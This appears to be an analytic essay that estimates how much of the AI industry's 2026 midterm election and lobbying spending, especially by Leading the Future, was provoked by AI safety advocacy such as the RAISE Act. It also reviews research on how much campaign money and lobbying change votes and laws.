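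Half seems too high. A super PAC with more than $100 million had little need to match Bores's donors dollar for dollar, and it may have been reacting to his legislation instead, which Fortune (2026) said had angered the group. If so, the group would have spent most of the $8 million however much he raised, and donors to his campaign don't need to count that money. But a donor who had paid for advocacy on the RAISE Act would have to count it as part of the cost of passing the bill.

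Leading the Future didn't oppose every candidate who had written an AI safety law. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and a later AI safety law, announced his own run for Congress two days after Bores. Neyman made the case for him too, in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*. But according to Transformer, Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by the June primary. Wiener went on to win his seat.

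Neyman's April reading of the super PAC's strategy may explain the difference. He thought it wanted credit for a defeat more than it wanted to cause one, so that the defeat would warn other politicians. A group with that aim should target someone who is likely to lose anyway. Donations that improve a candidate's chances could then make him a less attractive target, and the induced spending in the table could even be negative. In October, Neyman assumed the opposite, that a stronger Bores would attract more opposition spending. Neither assumption is well supported.

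### Did the attacks help him?

The table also assumes that attack ads hurt their targets. In April Neyman concluded that these ads had probably helped Bores. He had raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20 to 30 percent, mostly through small revisions, and he attributed part of the increase to the attacks. National reporters asked why AI billionaires were spending millions against a state legislator, and their stories gave Bores publicity that a first-time candidate for Congress rarely gets. Kelsey Piper reached a similar conclusion the day before the primary.

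A March poll fits this view. It put Bores narrowly in first place, at 20 percent, after $1.95 million of attack ads, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. But the poll came from Public First Action, which was backing him.

If the attacks did help the campaign, a donation that provoked more of them was worth more, and the allowance for them should have raised the estimate instead of lowering it. I would be wary of extending that conclusion to election day.

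Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million when Neyman wrote, so it spent more than two-thirds of its money after that, in the last two months. A candidate gets the story about angry billionaires early on, and further ads may only have the usual effect of ads.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence about whether the attacks helped or hurt him. Suppose one analyst believes they helped and gives him a 70 percent chance of losing, while another believes they hurt and gives him an 85 percent chance of losing. Someone who considered both views equally likely before the defeat should afterward give the second a probability of only 55 percent.

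The margin isn't much more informative. The attack ads decided the race if they moved votes away from Bores for less than $1,600 each, and they could have, since Neyman's April figure for the campaign's own ads was $700. It is also possible that Bores would have lost by 15,000 votes without the publicity. Bloomberg's money, the endorsements and $19 million of friendly spending all affected the same count, and nobody can observe how the race would have gone if Bores had raised a million dollars less. The super PAC opposed only one candidate, so there was no group of similar races to compare, and it may have picked him because he was already behind.

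Neyman's model also left out what the fight cost the attackers. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after the race, amid protests from OpenAI employees. That is three times what the group spent against Bores. If the race caused the withdrawal, provoking the attack left the opposition with less money than before.

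The outcome raises a separate doubt about the 1 in 5,000 figure. The value of electing Bores is the difference between him and whoever would win instead, and Lasher pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation, according to Rogelberg. Bores knew the subject far better than most legislators and had made it his priority, so the two were hardly interchangeable. But if Lasher delivers half of what Neyman hoped Bores would, a Bores victory was worth half as much as it would be against an indifferent rival. This correction is larger than the super PAC allowance, and it applies however much opponents spend.

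### Estimates that leave the opponents out

The Mongolian tobacco tax spreadsheet makes nearly the opposite assumptions from Neyman's model. It discounts for the chance of reversal, which Neyman didn't do for the laws that Bores might help to pass, but it doesn't include an opponent who responds to the campaign. An analyst who used its 1 percent chance of reversal for an AI law would be assuming that AI companies would hardly fight the law, as the spreadsheet assumes of the tobacco industry in Mongolia.

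ControlAI made a much bigger claim in 2026. The group, which campaigns for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), told potential donors that $50 million a year would give a 10 percent chance of achieving the ban, and $500 million a year about 30 percent. On those figures, each of the first ten percentage points costs $5 million a year, and each of the next twenty costs $22.5 million a year.

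ControlAI acknowledged that the numbers were mostly gut feeling. Two of the people who wrote the appeal guessed separately and got similar numbers. One of them had first considered the main barriers to a ban and the chance of getting past each, but distrusted the formal calculation because listing more barriers always lowers the result. That person settled on a guess somewhat below their original hunch. Critics complained that such a number shouldn't be the headline of a request for money, and one asked why the answer was 30 percent and not 3 or 0.003. ControlAI then changed the headline.

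Like a reversal discount, a chain of barriers can make success less likely but can't make the campaign harmful. One critic argued that the campaign could do harm, because warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments that came to see AI as a superweapon might race to build it. The estimate should subtract the harm from such a race, even though it wouldn't be counter-mobilization, since the governments wouldn't be fighting a rule.

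ControlAI replied that the founders of those companies, an entrepreneur and an AI researcher, were acting as people in those roles usually do. It added that democratic governments spread decisions across many people, which should favor caution once those people understand the danger. Another defender of the plan refused to weigh good outcomes against bad ones, arguing that humanity will almost certainly die without a ban and that a ban requires mass awareness.

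That last argument depends on how likely survival is without a ban. If the chance is close to zero, a campaign that backfires can barely lower it, so any chance of success justifies the campaign. If the chance is substantial, the risk of starting a government race has to be weighed against the possible benefit of a ban. For example, if a race would do half as much harm as the ban would do good, a campaign with a 10 percent chance of winning the ban would break even if it had a 20 percent chance of starting the race.

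## How much opposition spending did AI safety policy cause?

Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit. A reasonable middle estimate is that AI safety advocates caused about $9 million of that spending, though zero and $33 million are also defensible. Disclosure records list who gave, how much and when, but nobody can observe what those donors would have done if no one had campaigned for safety rules.

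### Lobbying since 2023

Every three months, federal lobbyists must disclose their clients and the issues they lobby on. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, used these filings to count the people lobbying on AI. The count rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number of organizations hiring them rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

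OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, gets lower numbers than Public Citizen. It searches for mentions of AI, while Public Citizen also includes mentions of data centers and autonomous vehicles. OpenSecrets found 460 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, nearly triple the year before, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. It found 774 in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

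These counts don't measure opposition to safety rules. Anyone who reports working on AI once in a year counts as an AI lobbyist, and Lockheed Martin's report listed AI on the same line as hypersonic missiles and the F-35. Some of the growth is relabeling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech lobbying group, said that people who used to lobby on tech policy have probably rebranded themselves as AI lobbyists, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Unions, universities and advocacy groups made 18 percent of the hires that Public Citizen counted in 2025.

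Spending by AI developers is easier to interpret, because AI is their whole business. OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023, its first year of federal lobbying (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, 2025). It spent nearly $3 million in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, 2026). In 2026, it spent $2.22 million in the first half of the year (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*) and $1.53 million in the third quarter.

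Anthropic spent $3.53 million and then $2.11 million, more than OpenAI in both periods. Since Anthropic supports stricter rules, its lobbying doesn't belong in a total for counter-mobilization, but widely quoted totals include it. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Anthropic accounts for a large share of either total.

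Older technology companies spend far more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But their filings cover issues ranging from taxes to app stores, so nobody can tell how much of that money went toward fighting AI safety rules.

State lobbying is the largest gap in these records. Because the main safety bills were state bills, much of the lobbying in response probably took place in Sacramento and Albany. Each state keeps its own lobbying records, so the federal figures would miss it.

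### What the super PACs raised and spent

In January 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million since their launch the previous August. Its filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) listed $50.3 million, according to NOTUS (2026). Almost all of that came from Greg Brockman, his wife, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had each given $12.5 million. The $125 million also includes money raised by affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors, and may include unpaid pledges.

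The group also claimed more cash than its filings showed. It said it had $70 million on hand at the end of 2025, while Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $49.6 million in the filings.

Another $25 million arrived in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. By then the network claimed more than $140 million. But the main super PAC had reported only $75.98 million in total by October 14, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Subtracting what it had raised through March leaves less than $1 million for the next six and a half months. So the main committee's fundraising had practically stopped before the Bores primary, though affiliates could still raise their own money.

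Spending totals are harder to compare because each source draws a different boundary:

- UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives Leading the Future's spending on primaries as $27.4 million.
- Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives its spending on general elections up to October 26 as $7.4 million.
- NDTV Profit's $54 million is for the network's whole midterm effort.
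- Sledge gives $50.7 million for the primaries, but this combines Leading the Future with its rival, Public First.
- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives more than $180 million, which counts donations instead of spending and includes Anthropic's.

The primary and general election figures for Leading the Future add up to about $35 million, which leaves $19 million of the $54 million unexplained. Late spending and state races probably account for some of it. For example, the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship. Affiliates also complicate the count. In South Carolina's Senate race, a new super PAC called Building the Future spent alongside Leading the Future's Republican arm, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the two groups as closely linked.

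Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees. Adding those transfers to what the recipients spent would count the same dollars twice.

Meta's own committees concentrate on state politics. One spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Meta also funds a committee in California, and Google and Meta both back another that focuses on the California legislature, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The $54 million doesn't include any of this spending.

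On the other side, Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. If both groups' numbers are right, the safety side outspent Leading the Future. Public First consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on the condition that the money not go to elections. That condition may not limit election spending much, since a restricted gift can free other money for campaigns. In the second quarter, the nonprofit sent almost $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

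The smaller groups on the safety side spent much less. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded partly by tech workers, had nearly $400,000 at the end of June and later spent more than $1 million against two candidates. Riccardi reported in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation.

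### Do the dates match?

If safety bills caused the opposition, spending should jump after them. The number of federal AI lobbyists rose fastest before any of the main bills existed:

| Year | Federal AI lobbyists | Rise on previous year | Main fights over AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,210 | 66% | None of the four below |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 40% | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 (September) |
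| 2025 | 3,570 | 15% | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act (June); the Senate drops the federal moratorium (July); California enacts SB 53, Scott Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047 (September) |

The largest increase came in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when companies in every sector were starting to use AI and Congress was starting to discuss it. Safety advocates may have contributed to the increase, since they were part of those discussions. SB 1047 and the later fights can't have caused it because they came later.

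Leading the Future fits the dates better. It launched in August 2025, about two months after the RAISE Act passed and less than two months after the Senate dropped the moratorium. The moratorium's defeat plausibly persuaded AI investors that lobbying alone wouldn't stop state laws. Overriding state rules was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), and AI lobbying income reached a record in the fourth quarter, while the RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature and Congress considered a second moratorium.

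But August 2025 is also about when a group would launch if it wanted to influence the 2026 midterms. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, had shown in the 2024 election how a single industry could do it. Donors also need time to organize, so SB 1047 could have prompted a super PAC that launched a year later. Five months of fundraising data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Even if the moratorium's defeat triggered the opposition spending, safety advocates were responsible for only part of that defeat. Many of the moratorium's opponents wanted to protect state laws on other subjects, such as child safety.

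### Other reasons to spend

The AI industry had many reasons to lobby apart from the safety movement. The number of federal lobbyists who mentioned data centers rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, and it grew faster than the number working on AI as a whole.

Filings for the third quarter of 2026 show that each company's lobbying budget covered several subjects. Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and a bill to make data center developers pay their own electricity costs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). OpenAI's subjects included copyright and antitrust protection as well as safety oversight, and Nvidia's included 6G networks, quantum computing and export controls. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing some kind of harm.

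Chip exports overlap with safety policy, however. Some candidates backed by Public First's committees want tighter export controls, so safety spending may have given Nvidia another reason to lobby. An analyst who excludes all of Nvidia's spending would leave out any lobbying that resulted.

The organizers' own explanations don't settle the question. Leading the Future's leaders and Anthropic each say they are responding to the other side. Both may believe this, but they also gain from saying it, because donors give more readily to a defense than to an attack.

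How Leading the Future spent its money is better evidence. It backed 48 candidates for Congress, many in safe seats and with little record on AI, which looks more like buying goodwill than punishing safety advocates. The campaign against Bores cost $8 million, or 15 percent of the total. Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but the industry didn't attack him the same way, so supporting a safety law was evidently not enough to make someone a target.

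The share of spending that safety policy caused could be lower or higher than 15 percent. Without the RAISE Act, the network might have spent that $8 million on another race. But fear of safety laws might also have persuaded donors to fund the whole network, including the friendly ads in safe seats.

### Estimating the induced share

The usual way to estimate what a campaign caused is to project what opponents would have spent without it and subtract that from what they did spend. The difference is the excess. Because other causes can also produce an excess, the estimate needs one more factor:

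Induced spending = (actual spending − baseline) × (share of the excess that the safety campaign caused)

OpenAI's lobbying spending, for example, rose by nearly 70 percent in 2025, from an implied $1.8 million or so to about $3 million. One baseline is the growth in lobbying by electric utilities, another industry with new business from AI. Their lobbying was on course to rise 14 percent that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025). At that rate OpenAI would have spent about $2 million, so the excess is about $1 million. The excess is slightly larger if the baseline is lobbying as a whole, which rose about 3.5 percent in the most recent annual figures, based on the 2024 totals in Scholtens's *Federal lobbying set new record in 2024* (2025).

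The result is different if the baseline is the company's own growth. If lobbying normally rises in proportion to revenue, OpenAI's lobbying rose more than expected only if its revenue grew by less than 70 percent. OpenAI is growing so fast that its revenue could easily have risen by more than that, in which case growth alone would explain the increase in lobbying.

Google and Microsoft face many of the same proposed rules as OpenAI. They spent about as much on lobbying in the first half of 2026 as in previous years, while OpenAI's spending nearly doubled. This suggests that OpenAI was mostly catching up with larger companies. It first spent more than $1 million in a quarter in 2026, whereas Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021. Still, large companies could have moved their existing lobbyists onto safety bills without spending more, so their flat totals don't prove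 that the bills had no effect on lobbying.

Nvidia's lobbying shows why the last factor in the formula matters. The company's market value rose about fivefold between late 2023 and October 2026. If its lobbying had grown in proportion, it would have risen from $640,000 in 2024 to $3.2 million a year. Nvidia spent $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of about $8 million a year. The excess is nearly $5 million a year, but much of it probably went to lobbying on chip sales abroad.

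For the super PACs, a growth rate is useless as a baseline. Leading the Future didn't exist in the previous election, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. The analyst has to judge what a rich new industry would have spent on the midterms anyway. Here are three cases for the $54 million:

| Case | Baseline | Excess | Share caused by safety campaign | Induced spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
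| Low | $54 million | $0 | Any | $0 |
| Middle | $27 million | $27 million | One third | $9 million |
| High | $5 million | $49 million | Two thirds | $33 million |

The low case uses Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, as its baseline. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 midterms, so AI investors could plausibly have spent a third as much without any safety movement. But the crypto industry was fighting regulation, so its spending is a poor guide to what AI investors would have done if they hadn't felt threatened. The low case therefore also assumes that data centers, child safety and other issues would have threatened them enough to spend that much.

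The high case is based on the technology industry's past behavior. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that tech money used to come mainly through executives' personal donations and corporate PACs. If AI investors had done the same, there would have been almost no super PAC spending, so the $5 million allows for a small amount. The two-thirds share is based on the assumption that legislation like SB 1047 and the RAISE Act worried investors more than everything else combined.

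For the middle case, suppose there was an even chance that the donors would have built a network of this size anyway. The expected baseline is then half of $54 million, which leaves an excess of $27 million. I attribute a third of that excess, or $9 million, to the safety campaign because it was a prominent threat but one of several. These fractions are judgments, and reasonable people would choose different ones. Raising the campaign's share to a half gives $13.5 million.

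The choice of total matters even more. Applying the middle case to the $140 million the network announced, instead of the $54 million it spent, gives $23 million. Spending is the better measure of what happened in the elections. But a large announced fund can frighten legislators before anyone spends it, and the network still had $34 million in late October.

Federal lobbying adds little to any of these cases. If safety advocacy caused a third of OpenAI's $1 million excess, it added about $0.3 million. State lobbying could add more, but no total is available.

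### What the method misses

Almost all of the main committee's $76 million came from the Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and the firm Andreessen and Horowitz founded. A baseline drawn from industry averages relies on many companies responding to costs in roughly predictable ways. But the baseline here depends on what a few very rich people would have done, and one of them changing his mind could move the total by $25 million.

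Subtracting a baseline also can't show which part of the safety campaign caused any spending above it. The cause might be SB 1047, the RAISE Act, the fight against the moratorium, or warnings about catastrophe that weren't tied to a bill. A donor choosing between a bill and a public campaign needs to know which of these caused the spending.

Timing also complicates the estimate. If advocacy made the industry spend in 2026 what it would otherwise have spent in 2028, it raised spending in 2026 but not the total over both elections. And if companies spent in expectation of bills that advocates hadn't yet written, the spending came before the bills, so comparing dates would wrongly suggest that advocacy didn't cause it.

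The estimate also leaves out any effect of a safety law on whom the industry targets. A change in targets can do harm even if the law causes no additional spending.

### Does each side's money bring out the other's?

Public First launched in November 2025 in response to Leading the Future, with plans to spend $50 million to $100 million. Prospective donors spoke of matching the industry dollar for dollar, according to danieleth's blog post at the time, *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. danieleth argued that this would be a good trade for the safety side, because politicians had always known that AI companies might spend heavily on elections and would be more surprised by a well-funded opponent than by another industry super PAC.

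Suppose each industry dollar leads the safety side to spend *s* dollars, and each safety dollar leads the industry to spend *r* dollars. One industry dollar then leads to a total of 1 / (1 − *rs*) industry dollars, including the original. If *rs* is 1 or more, spending grows without limit.

If all of Public First's $63 million was a response to the industry's $54 million, *s* is about 1.17. That is an upper limit, since Anthropic had other reasons to want rules. With this value of *s*, the middle estimate of $9 million grows to about $10 million if *r* is 0.1 and nearly $22 million if *r* is 0.5.

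The filings suggest that *r* was low. Leading the Future claimed $125 million before Anthropic's first gift in February 2026. Its claimed total rose by about $15 million by April, and its main committee raised almost nothing after that, although Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. The industry may not have needed new money because it still had plenty left. But there is little sign that it was trying to match its opponents' funding, while the safety side openly tried to match the industry's.

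The larger cost of escalation may have been the safety side's own defensive spending. At an *s* of 1.17, $9 million of induced opposition spending would have led the safety side to spend $10.5 million on defense.

### Brockman's $25 million

Opposition spending can also fall. At the end of September 2026, Brockman told OpenAI staff in an internal message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Common Dreams, *'Stand With the People'*, 2026, quoting The New York Times). They had been expected to give the super PAC Leading the Future a second $25 million (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026). Brockman wrote that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction for its employees. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages about the dispute.

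Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in mid-October that he wouldn't give again either. By then the network was also spending little on contested general elections, which Sledge attributes to the public's hostility to AI. Leading the Future says that money goes further in primaries, where voters don't yet know the candidates, and this was true before the public turned against AI.

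In the middle case, the safety campaign induced $9 million of opposition spending. If it also caused 36 percent of the $25 million withdrawal, the two effects cancel out, and any larger share means it reduced opposition money overall. The campaign plausibly deserves some credit, because the employees objected most strongly after the attack on Bores, whom safety donors had helped make a serious candidate. But Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives who had worked to make the super PAC "toxic." The wider public backlash against AI, which would have existed without the safety campaign, probably contributed too.

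A withdrawn donation is easier to replace than a lost law. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes this election cycle, most of it to Republicans, so they could replace Brockman's share. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in 2028.

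## How much does opposition money change what governments do?

If safety advocates caused about $9 million of the industry's election spending, the harm to safety rules depends on what that money achieved. Political scientists and economists have mostly found that money has small effects on voters, legislators and bills, though a small effect can still matter when the law at stake is very valuable. Hardly any of these studies separately measure the effect on repeal of existing laws, which an analyst needs to estimate a hazard rate.

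### What ads do to voters

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In most of them, a real campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, phone, ads or a visit. Researchers then compared their votes with those of voters the campaign had not contacted.

Close to a general election, the average effect of campaign contact was about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact persuades one voter in 800, and they think the evidence allows for one in 175 at most. They think this is because most voters vote by party and have already heard anything the campaign could tell them.

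Candidates in a primary share a party label, so voters need some other reason to choose. The pooled effect in primaries was 4.5 percentage points among the people reached, with a 95 percent interval of −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero. It combines only seven estimates, ranging from 0.4 points for robocalls to 42 points for a visit from the candidate, which a super PAC can't arrange. The most precise estimate for mail was 1.4 points. None of the seven tested television or online ads, which take much of a super PAC's budget.

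We can't tell from these numbers whether Leading the Future's $8 million caused Alex Bores's defeat. He lost by about four points. If the ads switched 1.4 percent of voters from Bores to Lasher, they moved the margin by 2.8 points and he would have lost without them. If they switched 4.5 percent, they moved it by nine points and decided the race. Both figures are well within the range the experiments allow.

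The effect of ads can also fade before the vote. In one experiment more than two months before a general election, television ads moved voters by 5.4 points when researchers measured the effect immediately and by about zero when they measured it later. Kalla and Broockman expect early persuasion to fade in primaries as well, though they are less sure of it. Some of Leading the Future's early attacks on Bores may therefore have worn off by June.

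Large sums can also fail in primaries. The crypto super PAC Fairshake spent more than $10 million opposing Illinois Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton in the March 2026 primaries, but she still won (Fortune, 2026).

### What contributions buy

A campaign contribution can influence a legislator directly, even if it wins no votes in the election. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes. In about three out of four cases, the effect of contributions was either not statistically significant or the opposite of what donors wanted.

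Such studies are hard to interpret because donors give to legislators who already agree with them. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo?*, avoided this problem by looking at close elections, where luck largely decides who wins. If companies benefit financially when a candidate they backed takes office, their share prices should rise compared with those of companies whose candidates narrowly lost. The researchers found no evidence that this happens.

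Contributions do seem to buy meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. These members were all donors, but the organization mentioned this only to a randomly selected group of offices. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

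Leading the Future's spending to support candidates in safe seats may also have bought meetings. Such access can help a company stop a bill or get a concession, but it doesn't guarantee support. Byron Donalds, whom the network backed for governor of Florida, later supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed, according to NDTV Profit. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

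The research on contributions covers gifts that the law caps at a few thousand dollars. A super PAC can spend millions against one legislator, so null results for contributions provide little evidence about how fear of such spending affects votes.

### What lobbying does to bills

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) studied 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying in Washington. They followed each one for four years (as noted in Kang 2015, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*), and on about 60 percent of the issues, policy didn't change at all. Defending the status quo was the biggest advantage a side could have. Having more money helped only slightly, partly because both sides of an issue usually had some rich allies.

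They found their issues by interviewing lobbyists. Kang instead took issues from the text of bills, and so included proposals that nobody took seriously. The study covers 538 federal energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. A policy here is the part of a bill that deals with one issue. Kang tracked each one because Congress often moves a policy from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power began in an energy bill that failed and became law in the financial industry bailout.

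Only 45 of the 538 policies became law. Energy companies and their trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying over the two years, yet Kang estimates that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points on average. An unopposed group would have had to spend at least $3 million on lobbying to change that chance by 1.2 points. Competing groups canceled out about a fifth of each other's direct effect.

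The largest estimate comes from one bill, Waxman-Markey, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

*The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019), estimated which companies the bill would have helped or hurt. Meng and Rode didn't trust what the companies said about this, according to DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019). They estimated how much each company's share price moved with the odds in a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass. Companies with more to gain or lose had spent more on lobbying.

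The expected winners spent more in total than the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent, according to EPIC, the university's energy policy institute. Meng and Rode put the expected cost to society of that 13-point drop at $60 billion.

The 13-point estimate comes from one bill and a model of lobbying as a contest, which Meng and Rode fitted to the companies' spending. They couldn't observe a Senate without lobbyists. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng's account of the work, lists other reasons people often give for the bill's failure, including Senator Ted Kennedy's death, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

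### Small effects can still pay

Kang estimates that energy companies' lobbying earned a return of 137 to 152 percent, even though its average effect was only 0.05 points. The return was high because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to the group that cared about it. A 1.2-point change in the chance of winning $500 million is worth $6 million and costs about $3 million in lobbying.

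Part of this result follows from an assumption. Disclosure forms show what a group spent on lobbying in total, but not how much went to each policy. To estimate the split, Kang assumes that each group keeps spending until its last dollar earns back exactly a dollar. If returns diminish, earlier dollars must have earned more than that, so lobbying had to come out profitable on average in the model, and the data affect only how profitable.

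An estimate of counter-mobilization should measure the effect of the money opponents spend beyond what they would have spent anyway. This added spending should buy less influence per dollar than their average. Meng and Rode also found diminishing returns, both for companies that would gain and for companies that would lose, according to emLab, the California research group that took part in the study.

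The harm to the public depends instead on how much the law is worth to them. If the hypothetical law is worth $100 million, lowering the chance of keeping it by 1.2 percentage points costs the public $1.2 million. For a national rule worth $10 billion, the same drop costs $120 million.

### Once the rule is law

The opponents of Waxman-Markey only had to preserve the status quo. Once an AI law is in force, the status quo favors the law, because a company that wants to be rid of it needs a legislature, a court or an agency to act. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes, but a bill to preempt state AI laws ordinarily needs 60 votes too.

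Whether Meng and Rode's finding applies to repeal therefore depends on why opposition lobbying did so well. If the reason was that blocking a bill is easier than passing one, the advantage moves to the safety side on the day the law takes effect. If companies facing a loss simply lobby harder or more skillfully, AI companies would keep that advantage for as long as the law costs them money. The study can't separate the two explanations because, on Waxman-Markey, the expected losers were also the ones defending the status quo. (Kang's 538 policies include proposals to repeal rules, but the results lump them in with everything else.)

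I think the first explanation is more likely, given how often the status quo won in the 98 issues Baumgartner studied. If it's right, 13 points is too high for a repeal campaign of the same size.

However, opponents can seek a small amendment that removes a law's costliest duty instead of repealing the whole law. Kang's solar tax credit example shows how easily a provision can be added to a large bill that Congress badly wants to pass, and $3 million is cheap for a company that expects to save hundreds of millions. Delay can be worth almost as much as repeal when the technology changes every few months, and opponents need only one win in Congress to preempt state laws.

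Companies can also try to influence the agencies that write the detailed rules putting a law into effect. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did, even though there was reason to suspect that companies would overwhelm regulators with technical material.

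Less evidence needn't mean less influence. Tran and colleagues review earlier research, some of which finds that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. But they also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that when an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. These findings don't give a price per percentage point, but they do suggest that an analyst should allow for more dilution through agencies than the low odds of repeal would imply.

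### The midterms as a test

In the November 2026 elections, the AI-funded group Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress. When NDTV Profit published its report, 41 of them had won and two races were still uncalled. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First, also AI-funded, won.

An 85 percent success rate may overstate the groups' influence, because they choose whom to back. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that three candidates Leading the Future backed in the spring were running in reliably Republican districts, and that President Trump had already endorsed two of them. Such candidates usually win without help. Pro-Israel groups had an even better record, with 169 of 185 tracked candidates winning, according to The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026), but they also lost several very expensive races.

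The two AI networks both had excellent primary records despite their opposing goals. Partway through the season, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Leading the Future had won 25 primaries and lost one, with two to come, and Public First had won every race it had entered except the one for Bores.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the twelve competitive general election races that had a result by November 4. The side that crypto and AI super PACs backed lost nine of them. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

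We can learn little from this count about opponents of AI safety rules. More than $64 million of the money spent on the losing side was crypto money in one race, the Ohio Senate race that Sherrod Brown won. Without Ohio, less than $11 million went to the losing side, which is less than went to the winning side. Of the nine defeats, only the South Carolina Senate race involved large spending by Leading the Future or its allies. Three involved crypto money and no AI money. Public First supplied some of the money on the losing side in Alabama, and it also had one of the wins, in Colorado.

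The four races still open on November 4 don't make the count any clearer. In Montana, Leading the Future's Republican arm backed Aaron Flint, while the pro-safety Guardrails Alliance campaigned against him. He lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, so the race counts as both a loss and a win for AI money. In California, the Guardrails Alliance also opposed Jimmy Gomez, who lost.

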